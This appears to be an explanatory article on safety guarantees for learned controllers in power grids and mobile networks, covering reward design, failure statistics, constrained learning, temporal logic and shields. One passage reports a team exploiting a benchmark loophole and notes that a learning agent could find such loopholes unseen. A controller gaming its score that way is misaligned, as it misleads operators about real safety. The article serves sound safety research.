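# Safety guarantees for learned controllers in power grids and mobile networks

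## Learned control in power grids and mobile networks

A learned controller is a program that chooses control actions by a rule it acquired in training. For power grids and mobile networks, the training is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and shifts towards those that earn a higher numerical score. Researchers are developing such controllers to reroute power, hold voltages steady, run batteries, tilt antennas and share out radio capacity. Because a bad action can cut off electricity or emergency calls, a good track record is a weak reason to hand over control, and part of the research aims for a stronger one, a safety guarantee. A safety guarantee is an argument from stated assumptions that certain states will not occur, or will occur no more often than a stated rate.

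What a guarantee has to cover depends on how the two systems fail, and how quickly.

### The power grid

The transmission grid carries electricity over long distances at high voltage, and distribution grids deliver it to homes and firms. Transmission system operators run the transmission grid from control centres, day and night. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists three constraints that operators must always respect: generation has to match consumption, voltage has to stay in a safe range, and no line may carry more than its thermal limit.

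Power grids must keep generation and consumption in balance because the wires store almost no energy. When generation falls short, the difference comes from the rotational energy of the generators, which slow down and lower the grid's frequency (50 hertz in Europe). A surplus raises it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), a grid is in its normal state only if frequency, voltage and power flows are all within set limits. The regulation defines a containment process, which stabilises the frequency after a disturbance, and a separate restoration process, which returns it to its nominal value. Containment reserves in continental Europe have to be fully active within 30 seconds, so automatic devices trigger them.

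Voltage is controlled more locally. It depends largely on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that moves back and forth between source and equipment without doing net work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers that voltage. Generators and the inverters of solar plants can do either, capacitors only supply it, and shunt reactors, which are large coils, only absorb it.

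The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal shows how quickly a grid can collapse. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, 355 MW of generation around Granada disconnected at 12:32:57 because of high voltage. Another 727 MW followed at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators tripped. At 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first event, the last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco opened. About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in service at 12:32, but staff switched the reactors by hand and could not connect the rest in time. Automatic load shedding started but could not stop a collapse caused by overvoltage.

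The panel found many interacting causes, one of which was that renewable plants ran with a fixed ratio of reactive to active power and so did not respond to voltage. Conventional automatic voltage control would address that, so the event is not an argument for learned control. It does show that some control loops cannot rely on a person to act.

The third constraint, the thermal limit, is the one on which most learning research has concentrated. Line loading is the flow on a line divided by its limit:

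ρ = |I| / I_max

A line that carries 900 amperes against a limit of 1,000 has ρ = 0.9, and a line with ρ above 1 is overloaded. Overloaded lines heat up and sag, and protection equipment eventually disconnects them. Their flow then moves to the remaining lines and may overload those too, since nobody can direct power from a chosen generator to a chosen customer.

Much of the research on learned grid control uses Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that the French operator RTE started in 2019, with its simulator Grid2Op. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, which has 118 buses (connection points), 186 lines and 62 generators, and requires a decision every five minutes. A line trips immediately if its load exceeds twice its limit, and otherwise once an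 overload has lasted more than three consecutive steps. A controller therefore has roughly 15 minutes to correct a milder overload.

Operators also plan for losses that have not happened yet. The N-1 criterion, in the wording that the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary* takes from the European rules, requires that the elements still in operation after a contingency can accommodate the new situation without violating security limits. Suppose three identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, carry 240 MW between them. Each has a loading of 0.8 and looks comfortable. Engineers estimate the effect of an outage with a line-outage distribution factor L, the fraction of the lost line's flow that shifts to a given remaining line:

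new flow = old flow + L × flow on the lost line

For three identical lines, L is 1/2, so if one failed, each remaining line would carry 80 + 40 = 120 MW, a loading of 1.2. The grid is within its limits now but fails N-1. To satisfy N-1, the three lines together can carry at most 200 MW.

The available actions differ in cost and in speed, with these orders of magnitude:

| Action | What it changes | Time it needs |
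|---|---|---|
| Battery charging or discharging | Active power at one point | Under a second to start; stored energy limits the duration |
| Reactive power from generators and inverters | Voltage nearby | Up to a few seconds where control is automatic |
| Shunt reactors and capacitors | Voltage nearby, in steps | Fast once the switch closes; manual operation adds processing time |
| Line switching and bus splitting | The paths open to the flow | About a tenth of a second for the breaker; far longer to study the consequences |
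| Redispatch | Where power enters the grid | Minutes, because generators have ramp limits |

Redispatch means changing the planned output of generators. Generation and consumption must always balance, so a change at one generator forces a change at another, as *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Power Grids* (2024) points out. Ramp limits make redispatch slow. A generator at 150 MW with a maximum of 200 MW and a ramp limit of 10 MW per five-minute step can add min(200 − 150, 10) = 10 MW in the next step. If relieving an overload required a 40 MW shift, it would take four steps, and under the L2RPN rules the line would trip before the fourth took effect.

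Switching costs little by comparison. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, note that it relies on remotely controllable circuit breakers that grids already have, which can often operate tens of thousands of times. Bus splitting is the less familiar form of switching. A substation has two or more busbars, the conductors to which lines, loads and generators connect, and dividing these elements between two busbars turns one node of the network into two. However, a single switching action changes flows across the whole network, including in places the operator may not have been watching.

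### The mobile network

A base station serves the phones in the area around it, called its cell, through one or more antennas. Neighbouring cells often use the same frequencies and interfere with one another. One way to manage this interference is to adjust an antenna's tilt, the angle at which its beam points below the horizon. A steeper tilt shrinks the cell and reduces interference in neighbouring cells, but may leave a gap in coverage at the edge. A shallower tilt extends the cell but increases interference in its neighbours. Changing the tilt of one cell's antenna therefore affects other cells too.

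The scarce resource within a cell is the resource block, a small piece of spectrum (twelve adjacent subcarriers) for a short time. A 20 MHz 4G carrier has 100 resource blocks side by side in frequency. A slice is a share of the network that an operator reserves for one kind of service, with its own performance targets, such as high data rates for video or very short delays for remote control of machines.

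Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025), in *On AI Verification in Open RAN*, study a learned controller that divides the blocks among three slices every 250 milliseconds and also picks the rule each slice uses to serve its users. It observes bit rates, packet counts and the amount of data waiting to be sent. One bad split can make a service with a 10-millisecond delay target miss it. If the low-delay slice gets 20 blocks that carry 0.5 Mbit/s each, 10 Mbit/s in all, while 12 Mbit/s arrive, then 0.5 Mbit is waiting after 250 milliseconds, and the last packet in the queue needs another 50 milliseconds to get out.

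Controllers of this kind need a place to run, and Open RAN provides one. The radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network made up of base stations and antennas. Traditionally one vendor supplied it as a closed product. The Open RAN architecture splits the base station into a radio unit, a distributed unit and a central unit with open interfaces between them, and adds a platform for control applications, the RAN intelligent controller (RIC). Barker, Ebrahimi Dorcheh and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Native Open RAN*, sort the applications by how quickly they act:

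| Application | Where it runs | Time scale | Typical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| dApp | Beside the distributed and central units | Below 10 ms | Scheduling, classifying spectrum |
| xApp | Near-real-time RIC | 10 ms to 1 s | Slicing, power, mobility, interference |
| rApp | Non-real-time RIC | Above 1 s | Demand forecasts, policies, managing trained models |

The dApp layer is a proposed extension of the architecture for decisions where communicating with a central controller would take too long. Delay also matters in the slower layers. Barker and colleagues stress that by the time an application has received its measurements, computed an action and sent it back, the network's state has changed. A safety check that assumes fresh measurements may therefore approve an action suited only to the network's earlier state.

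### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning describes control as a repeated exchange. At each step the controller observes a state *s*, for instance the flows, generation and switch positions of a grid, and takes an action *a*. The environment moves to a new state with some probability that the controller need not know, and returns a number, the reward *r*. The policy is the rule that maps what the controller observes to the action it proposes. Training looks for a policy with a high expected discounted return:

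V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The learning itself consists of many small corrections. In one basic method the program keeps an estimate of V for each state and, after every step, moves it a little towards what it has just seen:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

If the old estimate is 10, the reward is 1, the next state is worth 8, γ = 0.99 and the learning rate α is 0.1, the bracket is 1 + 7.92 − 10 = −1.08. The estimate falls to 9.892 because the state turned out slightly worse than the program had assumed. Real grids have far too many states for a table of values, so a neural network replaces the table to make the method scale, and often a second network represents the policy. As a result, no engineer can read the policy and see what it will do.

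Someone has to choose the reward that a grid controller learns from. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, by Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, adds up three terms: a constant for each step the grid survives, with weight 1; a term between −1 and 1 for overloads and spare capacity, with weight 0.5; and a penalty between −1 and 0 for the cost of redispatch, also with weight 0.5. The weights, which came from a search over candidate values, set the trade-off between overloads and money, but the formula does not forbid any state.

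### Why operators are interested

One reason to use learned control is the number of possible decisions. A substation with ten elements and two busbars allows 2⁹ = 512 arrangements, and two such substations allow 262,144. Van der Sar and colleagues report about 65,000 possible actions at each step in a competition grid with only 36 substations. Optimising over all switching choices is a nonlinear, NP-hard problem with discrete variables, so solvers simplify the physics or consider only a few substations. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for learned grid control, reports that human operators currently change the topology by hand, based on past practice. A trained neural network can produce an action almost at once because the hard computation was done during training.

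Uncertainty in power grids is also growing. Van der Sar and colleagues cite projections that consumption in the Netherlands will rise by 30% between 2024 and 2033 while the share of controllable energy sources falls by about 40%. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) surveys applications well beyond switching, from frequency regulation to demand management. For mobile networks, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* that rules and conventional optimisation remain effective under well-defined conditions, but argue that they become hard to design and maintain when traffic, objectives and constraints keep changing.

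How much learning adds is less certain than these arguments suggest. The controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues has no learned decision rule. It proposes actions by optimisation and from a library, simulates each one ten minutes ahead, and picks the best. It completed 189 of 208 one-week test scenarios, and 99% of its decisions took less than 0.77 seconds. The team had tried learned components in earlier versions and found no detectable benefit; a policy that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. They limit this result to the models and features they tested, and learned agents have won earlier editions of the competition. Still, speed alone is a weak reason to use a learned controller on a grid that allows five minutes per decision, though it is a stronger reason for a slice controller that has only a quarter of a second.

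### Why a high average reward is not safety evidence

A controller can have a higher average reward than another and still cause rare blackouts. Suppose that survival adds 1 per step to the reward of Marzari and colleagues, so that the maximum per step is 1.5. Controller A receives 1.20 in every step and never fails. Controller B runs the lines closer to their limits and receives 1.30, but in one month out of 200 it blacks out the grid halfway through and receives nothing for the rest of the month. B's average is 1.30 × 199.5/200, or about 1.297. Because this is higher than A's average, training favors B, even though B causes a blackout roughly every 17 years.

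Discounting makes the problem worse. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a reward 24 hours away has a weight of 0.99²⁸⁸, about 0.055, so an action that saves a little now but leads to collapse tomorrow can have a higher discounted return than one that prevents the collapse.

A larger penalty for blackouts helps in this example, but the trade still increases the total reward if the gain is large enough. Marzari and colleagues also use a separate cost signal, which is positive whenever a line exceeds 95% of its capacity, and safe reinforcement learning methods keep the accumulated cost below a threshold. This is closer to what an operator means by safety. However, these methods normally limit the expected cost, so a controller can stay below the threshold on average and still have a few very bad runs.

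A controller can also score better by exploiting the benchmark's rules. In the 2026 competition, a simulated attacker disconnects lines, but the rules cancel an attack on a region if one of its attackable lines is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues used this rule by keeping one such line disconnected in each region. Across 764 local scenarios, the number of attacks fell from 2,378 to 62, and the number of scenarios the controller completed rose from 679 to 706. They note that the drop in attacks measures exposure, not how well the controller withstands an attack, and that a real attacker who could pick another line might exploit the lost redundancy. The researchers documented this loophole, but a reinforcement learner could also find one, and the only evidence would be its score.

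Even without tricks, a controller can complete more scenarios and still score lower. One controller completed 184 of 208 scenarios in the validation phase with a score of 72.93, then 189 of 208 in the final phase with a score of 64.39. The team has not yet isolated the cause.

### What testing can and cannot show

The obvious remedy is to count failures instead of reward. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on one well-chosen scenario and tested it on 1,000 others, each one week long. The agent operated the grid successfully in 965 of them. This is a respectable result for a simple method, but the 35 failures amount to nearly two per year of operation.

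What if it had passed all 1,000? Let *p* be the probability of failure in one trial. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest *p* that the data do not rule out at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance equals 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand weeks without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 1,000 weeks, or one failure in a little over six years.

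The 3/n bound also gives the operating time needed to demonstrate a target failure rate. To show that a controller fails less than once in ten years (87,600 hours), an operator sets 3/n equal to 1/87,600, which gives n = 262,800 hours, or 30 years without a failure. If one failure occurs, the constant rises from 3 to about 4.7 and the required time rises to about 47 years.

The upper bound on a controller's failures per day depends on how long it has run without failure under realistic conditions, not on how many decisions it made in that time. A controller that acts every 250 milliseconds makes 345,600 decisions a day, so one day without a failure gives an upper bound of about 9 failures per million decisions. That is still three failures a day.

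The hours of operation must also be independent. A hundred identical controllers on a hundred grids would collect 30 years of operation in under four months, but if one storm or one software fault can bring them all down, their hours are not separate trials. Retraining restarts the count, since the new policy is a different controller. Thirty simulated years are easy to produce, but they bound the failure rate only in the simulator, under the events its developers included. Van der Sar and colleagues point out that the basic L2RPN rules correspond to a setting in which nothing fails unexpectedly. The later versions with an attacker are harder, but they still do not check N-1, which requires covering every outage of a single component. A grid with 186 lines also has 17,205 possible pairs of line outages, each of which can coincide with any pattern of wind, sun and demand.

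Testing is still worth doing because it finds faults and can expose a model that is plainly wrong. But operators need failures to be very rare, and showing that they are requires reasoning about situations that have not come up.

### Advice, action and the assured control loop

The importance of such reasoning depends on who carries out the action. In advisory use, which is the older idea, the controller proposes an action and a person decides whether to take it. *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support* (2017) describes using RTE data to learn from years of past decisions and suggest remedial actions to dispatchers, who could then test a suggestion in a full simulation. In closed-loop use, the system executes the action without human approval.

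The safety of advisory use depends on how well a person can recognise a bad proposal, which is why *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) treats recommendations that operators can audit as a separate challenge from good performance. The person also needs enough time to review each proposal. A dispatcher may have some minutes to study a switching action, but nobody can review four slice allocations a second, so an xApp has to work in closed loop, and people can only set its bounds in advance and watch the results.

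An assured control loop surrounds a learned policy with safeguards that do not rely on the policy behaving well. Engineers begin with a safety requirement, which specifies precisely which states or sequences of states must not occur, or how rarely they may. They use this requirement and a mathematical model of the grid or radio network to build a shield, which checks each proposed action at run time and replaces it if it could lead to a violation. For some voltage and frequency problems, they can instead restrict the policy's form so that the trained policy is always stable. Before the policy is used, neural network verification proves that the trained network has a given property for every input in a stated range. A simpler fallback controller, verified for a known set of states, takes over when there is reason to distrust the learned one. Controllers on the same network need coordination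 because they can undo each other's guarantees. The loop also needs a way to detect errors in the model and data, since every proof rests on them. Outside the loop are live trials, operators who can intervene, and the laws, reliability rules and safety standards that determine what counts as enough evidence.

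## From a safety requirement to a shield

The assured control loop starts from a safety requirement, and the form of that requirement determines how much a controller may fail and still comply. Common forms are a limit on an average, a limit on a probability, and a limit that holds at every step.

### Limits on an average

Let c(s, a) be a cost, for instance 1 in every step in which some line is overloaded and 0 otherwise. A constrained Markov decision process is a reinforcement learning problem with such a cost and a limit d on it:

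maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R its expected return and J_C its expected cost, which in this example is the average per step. With d = 0.001 the grid may be overloaded 0.1% of the time, which is 8.76 hours a year. The formula does not restrict how those hours are distributed. They could be 105 separate five-minute overloads or one overload that lasts almost nine hours. Because J_C is an expectation, the grid could also be overloaded for 87.6 hours in one year out of ten and not at all in the other nine.

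The usual training method turns the limit into a price. It subtracts the excess cost from the return, multiplied by a number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts λ as training proceeds:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

Suppose λ = 5, the step size η is 1,000, and the current policy overloads a line in 0.4% of steps. This exceeds the 0.1% limit by 0.003, so λ rises to 8 and the next round of training penalizes overloads more heavily. If the rate then drops to 0.05%, λ falls to 7.5. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation.

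The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty for unsafe behaviour, always lags behind the policy. It keeps rising as long as the policy exceeds the safety limit, so it peaks just as the policy returns to the limit, and by then it is too high. The policy becomes overcautious, the multiplier falls, and violations return. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identified this oscillation as typical of integral control, in which a controller reacts only to accumulated error, and damped it with terms that react to the present error and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another update rule that reduces the oscillation, so far only in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces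 the single multiplier with a neural network that sets one for each state, and reports that this worsens the instability unless a further penalty term stabilises it.

Even a perfectly stable method would produce a policy that meets the limit only on average, and only at the end of training. Policies during training often violate the limit, which matters if training continues on a live network.

### Limits on a probability, and hard limits

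A second kind of requirement bounds the chance that anything goes wrong at all. With U as the set of unsafe states and h as a number of steps:

P(the system enters U within h steps) ≤ p

The horizon h matters as much as p. A risk of one in a million per five-minute step sounds negligible, but a year has 105,120 such steps:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁵¹²⁰ ≈ 0.10

That is a 10% chance of at least one failure a year. To keep the yearly figure at 1%, the risk per step has to stay just under one in ten million. At a risk of one in a million per step, the slice controller, which acts every 250 milliseconds, would have a 29% chance of at least one failure in a day. Without a time horizon, the requirement becomes nearly useless for some systems, because an event with a small constant probability at each step eventually happens.

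The third kind of requirement is a hard limit:

s_t ∉ U for every step t

A hard limit permits no violation in any circumstances the model includes, however unlikely they are. Operators already think this way when they apply N-1, which ignores how probable each outage is. But a hard limit may be impossible to meet. If the model includes the possibility that a generator fails at every start, there may be no action that is absolutely safe.

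### Stating requirements in temporal logic

Many requirements concern sequences of states. For example, an overload is harmful only if it lasts long enough. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses such requirements by adding a few operators to "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). Xp means that p holds in the next step, Gp that p holds in every step from now on, and Fp that p holds at some point.

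In the competition grid described earlier, a line trips once an overload has lasted more than three consecutive steps. With o for "this line is overloaded", the requirement that this never happens reads:

G ¬(o ∧ Xo ∧ XXo ∧ XXXo)

A mobile operator might require that an emergency call that is waiting for resource blocks receives them at once or within the next two steps. With w for "a call is waiting" and r for "the call receives its blocks":

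G (w → (r ∨ Xr ∨ XXr))

At 250 milliseconds per step, the deadline is half a second.

Both formulas are safety properties in the technical sense, which means that a finite recording can prove any violation. For example, four overloaded steps in a row prove a violation. No finite recording can prove a violation of G(w → Fr), the requirement that every waiting call is eventually served, because the call could still be served after the recording ends. A component that only blocks bad actions cannot directly enforce a requirement like this, so engineers usually have to add a deadline.

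The next step is to convert the formula into a small automaton that runs alongside the model. For the overload rule, the automaton counts consecutive overloaded steps from 0 to 3 and has a failure state. Adding the counter to the description of the grid turns a forbidden sequence into a forbidden state. "Line overloaded, counter at 1" and "line overloaded, counter at 3" are now different states, and in the second the controller has one step left to relieve the line.

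### Computing the safe set

A shield relies on a safe set, a set of states from which some available action always keeps the system within the set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains how to compute a shield from a requirement and a model, and a small example can show the whole computation.

Suppose a remote base station has lost its grid supply. A battery holding b units powers the station, which uses zero or one unit in each step. A diesel generator needs two steps to start. The learned controller was trained with a reward for saving fuel, and in each step it either waits or starts the generator.

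Each state of the model consists of the battery level b and the condition of the generator, which is off, starting (with one more step to go) or running. Nobody knows in advance whether a step will drain a unit from the battery, so the model is a game in which the environment decides this as the controller's opponent and may choose the worst case. If the controller waits at (b, off), the next state is (b, off) or (b − 1, off). If it starts the generator, the next state is (b, starting) or (b − 1, starting), and one step later the generator runs and carries the load. The unsafe state is a shortage, in which the load demands a unit that the battery does not have.

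The computation works backwards from the shortage. It begins with all the other states, W₀, and repeatedly discards those from which the opponent can force the system out:

W_{k+1} = {s in W_k : some action leads into W_k whatever the opponent does}

The first round discards (0, off) and (0, starting), because the next unit of demand causes a shortage whatever the controller does. The second discards (1, off), because waiting may lead to (0, off) and starting may lead to (0, starting), both already discarded. The third round discards nothing. (2, off) stays because starting leads at worst to (1, starting) and then to (0, running), where the generator meets the demand. The computation stops when a round discards nothing, and the remaining states form the safe set W.

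In a safe state, the shield permits the actions that lead into W whatever the opponent does. Starting is therefore safe only if b ≥ 2. Waiting may lower b by 1 and must leave at least 2, so it is safe only if b ≥ 3. The table compares this result with a simpler check that tests only whether the next state could be a shortage.

| Battery level, generator off | Starting | Waiting | Waiting under a one-step check |
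|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | Safe | Safe | Permitted |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | Permitted |
| 1 | Too late | Unsafe | Permitted |
| 0 | Too late | Unsafe | Blocked |

The one-step check permits waiting at b = 2 because the battery will still hold at least one unit afterwards. But if only one unit is left to cover the next two steps, no later action can rule out a shortage. The check only blocks an action at b = 0, which is too late to prevent one.

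Looking two steps ahead makes the same mistake at b = 2, but looking three steps ahead is enough. In general, a generator that takes k steps to start requires a lookahead of k + 1 steps. If a generator takes half an hour to start and the controller acts every five minutes, it requires a lookahead of seven steps. The backward computation doesn't require choosing a depth, because it runs until the set stops changing.

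Alshiekh and colleagues use a similar example, a water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Their shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve can close again.

### Before or after the policy

Engineers can place a shield before or after the policy. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions, and the policy chooses among them. At b = 2 the list contains only "start". A post-shield checks the action the policy has chosen and replaces it only if it is unsafe, so at b = 2 it would replace "wait" with "start".

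A post-shield works with a policy that nobody can modify, such as one from an outside supplier. Its weakness is that when it replaces an unsafe action, its choice among the safe actions can be arbitrary. If the policy ranks several actions, the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, let the user choose the replacement rule and mention three options: a fixed action, the action with the least risk, and the safe action ranked highest by the policy's own estimates.

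### The guarantee as a theorem

For a shield of this kind, the guarantee takes the following form. Suppose that:

1. the system starts in a state that belongs to W;
2. the shield knows the current state at every step;
3. every transition of the real system is one that the model allows;
4. the system executes only actions that the shield permits.

Then, whatever the policy proposes, the system stays in W and never enters an unsafe state.

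The proof is by induction. If the state at step t is in W, at least one permitted action exists, because the computation discarded every state without one. Each permitted action leads to a state in W for every move the model allows, and by the third assumption the real system makes one of those moves. So the state at step t + 1 is also in W.

The argument does not depend on any property of the neural network, so the theorem holds for an excellent policy, an untrained one or one that an attacker has tampered with, as long as the shield itself is intact. Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation, whatever the controller did afterwards.

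The shield's guarantee holds only if the assumptions do. A charge sensor that reads 3 when the battery holds 2 breaks the second assumption, and the shield permits a wait that it should have blocked. An unexpected load that drains two units in one step breaks the third. The fourth rules out any delay between check and execution that would let the state change. In their construction, Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, since no strategy can protect against events that nobody described. The guarantee therefore ends when the real system departs from the model, and detecting such departures is a separate task.

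### Probabilistic shields

The battery model assumes the worst in every step. That is reasonable for a drain that happens often, but it becomes wasteful when the worst case is rare, and it fails when no action excludes the worst case. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced shields that work with probabilities instead. Such a shield computes the risk of an action, meaning the probability of a violation if the controller takes this action now and the safest ones from then on:

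risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and V(s′) is the smallest achievable probability of a violation from s′.

Suppose each step drains a unit with probability 0.1, independently of the others. At b = 1, starting the generator leads to a shortage only if both the next two steps drain a unit, so the risk is 0.1² = 0.01. At b = 2, starting has no risk. Waiting at b = 2 leads to b = 1 with probability 0.1, so the risk of waiting is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. If the operator tolerates a risk of 0.005, waiting at b = 2 looks acceptable.

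However, the shield repeats this calculation at the next step and permits waiting again. A policy that waits whenever permitted will eventually lose a unit and reach b = 1, where the safest action has a risk of 0.01. The total probability of a shortage exceeds the operator's limit of 0.5% after seven waits and approaches 1% as waiting continues, although no single wait exceeded the threshold.

In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) discuss this flaw and accept it. The alternative, a shield that remembers risks already taken, would also block actions after those risks had passed without harm. Accepting the flaw is defensible for a robot in training, but harder to defend where a regulator asks for a failure rate, because the threshold set in the shield is not the failure rate the operator gets.

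In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved that when the tolerated risk is strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can always enforce the limit without interfering with some safe policy. The proof needs only a five-state model, in which chance leads to one of two situations with equal probability. In each, the controller can take a safe action or one that certainly causes a failure. If the limit is 0.5, a policy that takes the bad action in only one situation complies, but a policy that takes it in both fails with certainty. The shield has information only about the situation that occurred, not about what the policy would have done in the other. If it blocks the bad action, it may be interfering with a safe policy, and if it permits the action in both situations, it lets an unsafe policy through.

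Heck and colleagues then describe three shields that are still achievable. An optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted safely in situations it did not reach. It permits every safe policy but does not guarantee that the risk stays within the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted unsafely in those situations. It guarantees the limit, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a classical shield that tolerates no risk. A third shield falls between these two and fixes in advance where the tolerated risk may be taken. They build it from logs of past behaviour, adding recorded choices one at a time as long as the worst-case risk stays within the limit.

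In one test, a device has to serve requests before its battery runs out. Without a shield, an agent that ignored safety failed with probability 0.479, against a limit of 0.05. An older type of probabilistic shield, which checks each step separately, permitted every action and so did not reduce the failure probability. The classical shield reduced it to zero and permitted 77% of the agent's choices. The shield built from logs reduced it to exactly 0.05 and permitted 85%. The gain over the classical shield varies widely. For a delivery drone that chose its actions at random, the shield built from logs permitted no more actions than the classical one.

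The second result avoids the impossibility by requiring more information from the policy. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the controller a violation budget, the probability of failure that it may still use up. With each action, the policy must also output how it divides the remaining budget among the possible next states. The shield accepts the choice only if the expected budget after the step does not exceed the budget before it, and if each of those states receives at least its own unavoidable risk. This division supplies the information the shield lacks in the five-state example, which is what the policy would do in situations that did not occur. The paper proves that, under conditions mainly about how the model simplifies the real system, every policy the shield accepts is safe, and safe policies lose little or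 no reward by complying with the shield.

In the battery example, suppose the controller has a budget of 0.005 at b = 2 and chooses to wait. The battery drains to b = 1 with probability 0.1, and that state must receive a budget of 0.01, which uses 0.001 of the current budget. The remaining 0.004 goes to the case in which nothing drains. That case has probability 0.9, so its budget is 0.004 / 0.9 ≈ 0.0044. A second wait without a drain reduces the budget to 0.0038. After six such waits it is 0.0006, less than the 0.001 needed for a seventh, so the controller has to start the generator. The total risk is (1 − 0.9⁶) × 0.01 ≈ 0.0047, which is within the limit.

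### Where the probabilities come from

All of this assumes that the transition probabilities, such as the 0.1, are known. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend an earlier shield, from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), to probabilities estimated from samples. They compute a confidence interval for each transition probability and assume the worst values within those intervals.

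If 10 out of 100 observed steps drained a unit, the 95% interval for the drain probability runs from about 0.05 to 0.18. At the upper end, the risk of waiting once at b = 2 is 0.176³ ≈ 0.0055, so a limit of 0.005 rules out even the first wait. More data would narrow the interval and allow the controller more actions. Samples alone cannot show that a transition is impossible, so the method also requires either a list of the transitions that exist or a lower bound on their probabilities.

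Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this on media streaming, a grid world and the game Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Where a shield existed, the measured safety stayed above the required level, whereas shields based on plain estimates of the probabilities often fell below it. Each measurement used only 15 episodes, so the proof is better evidence than the experiment. The proof holds with 95% confidence in the learned model, so an operator also has to allow for the remaining 5% risk that the model is wrong.

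Other researchers learn the risk directly, without a model of the environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate the probability that a sequence of actions will end safely, and they report considerably safer training on navigation tasks. The formal guarantee of a related method, *ProSh* (2025), depends on how accurate such a learned estimate is. This brings back the original difficulty, because the safety of one neural network now depends on another.

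### How the computation grows

The backward computation takes time proportional to the size of the model's graph, and its probabilistic version takes time proportional to the number of states, actions and steps in the horizon. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. A battery with levels from 0 to 100 and a generator with three conditions have 303 states. Ten such sites that draw on a common line have 303¹⁰, about 6.5 × 10²⁴. Könighofer and colleagues say current methods can handle up to billions of states.

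The main remedy is to leave out everything that does not affect safety. The shield's model can omit the price of diesel, for example, even though the policy needs it. The model can also be coarse, as long as it never overstates how safe a state is. A battery with 2.9 units has to count as 2, because rounding up to 3 would permit a wait that can end in a shortage. Coarser models are smaller but make the shield block more actions, so designers have to find a workable balance for each system.

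Using a finished shield takes much less computation than constructing it. Heck and colleagues' slowest shield answered about 700 queries a second on an ordinary processor core, and memory use stayed below 500 MB. This is fast enough for an xApp, though their largest model had only about 87,000 states.

Building the model also takes human effort. Pranger and Könighofer released a Python library that connects shield computation to standard reinforcement learning software, and they say modelling is the main work that remains. The user also has to write a function that translates the controller's observations into states of the model. An error in that function would break the theorem's second assumption without any visible sign.

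### What a shield does to training

A shield can be active both during and after training. It often speeds up learning by blocking actions that would end the episode. In the grid-world and driving experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents learned faster and never violated the requirement, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In an experiment of Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to deliver a package past buildings in gusty wind. Shields with risk thresholds of 3% and 5% led to faster learning and a higher reward than no shield or one that forbade all risk. The shield that forbade all risk forced the drone to fly all the way around the building.

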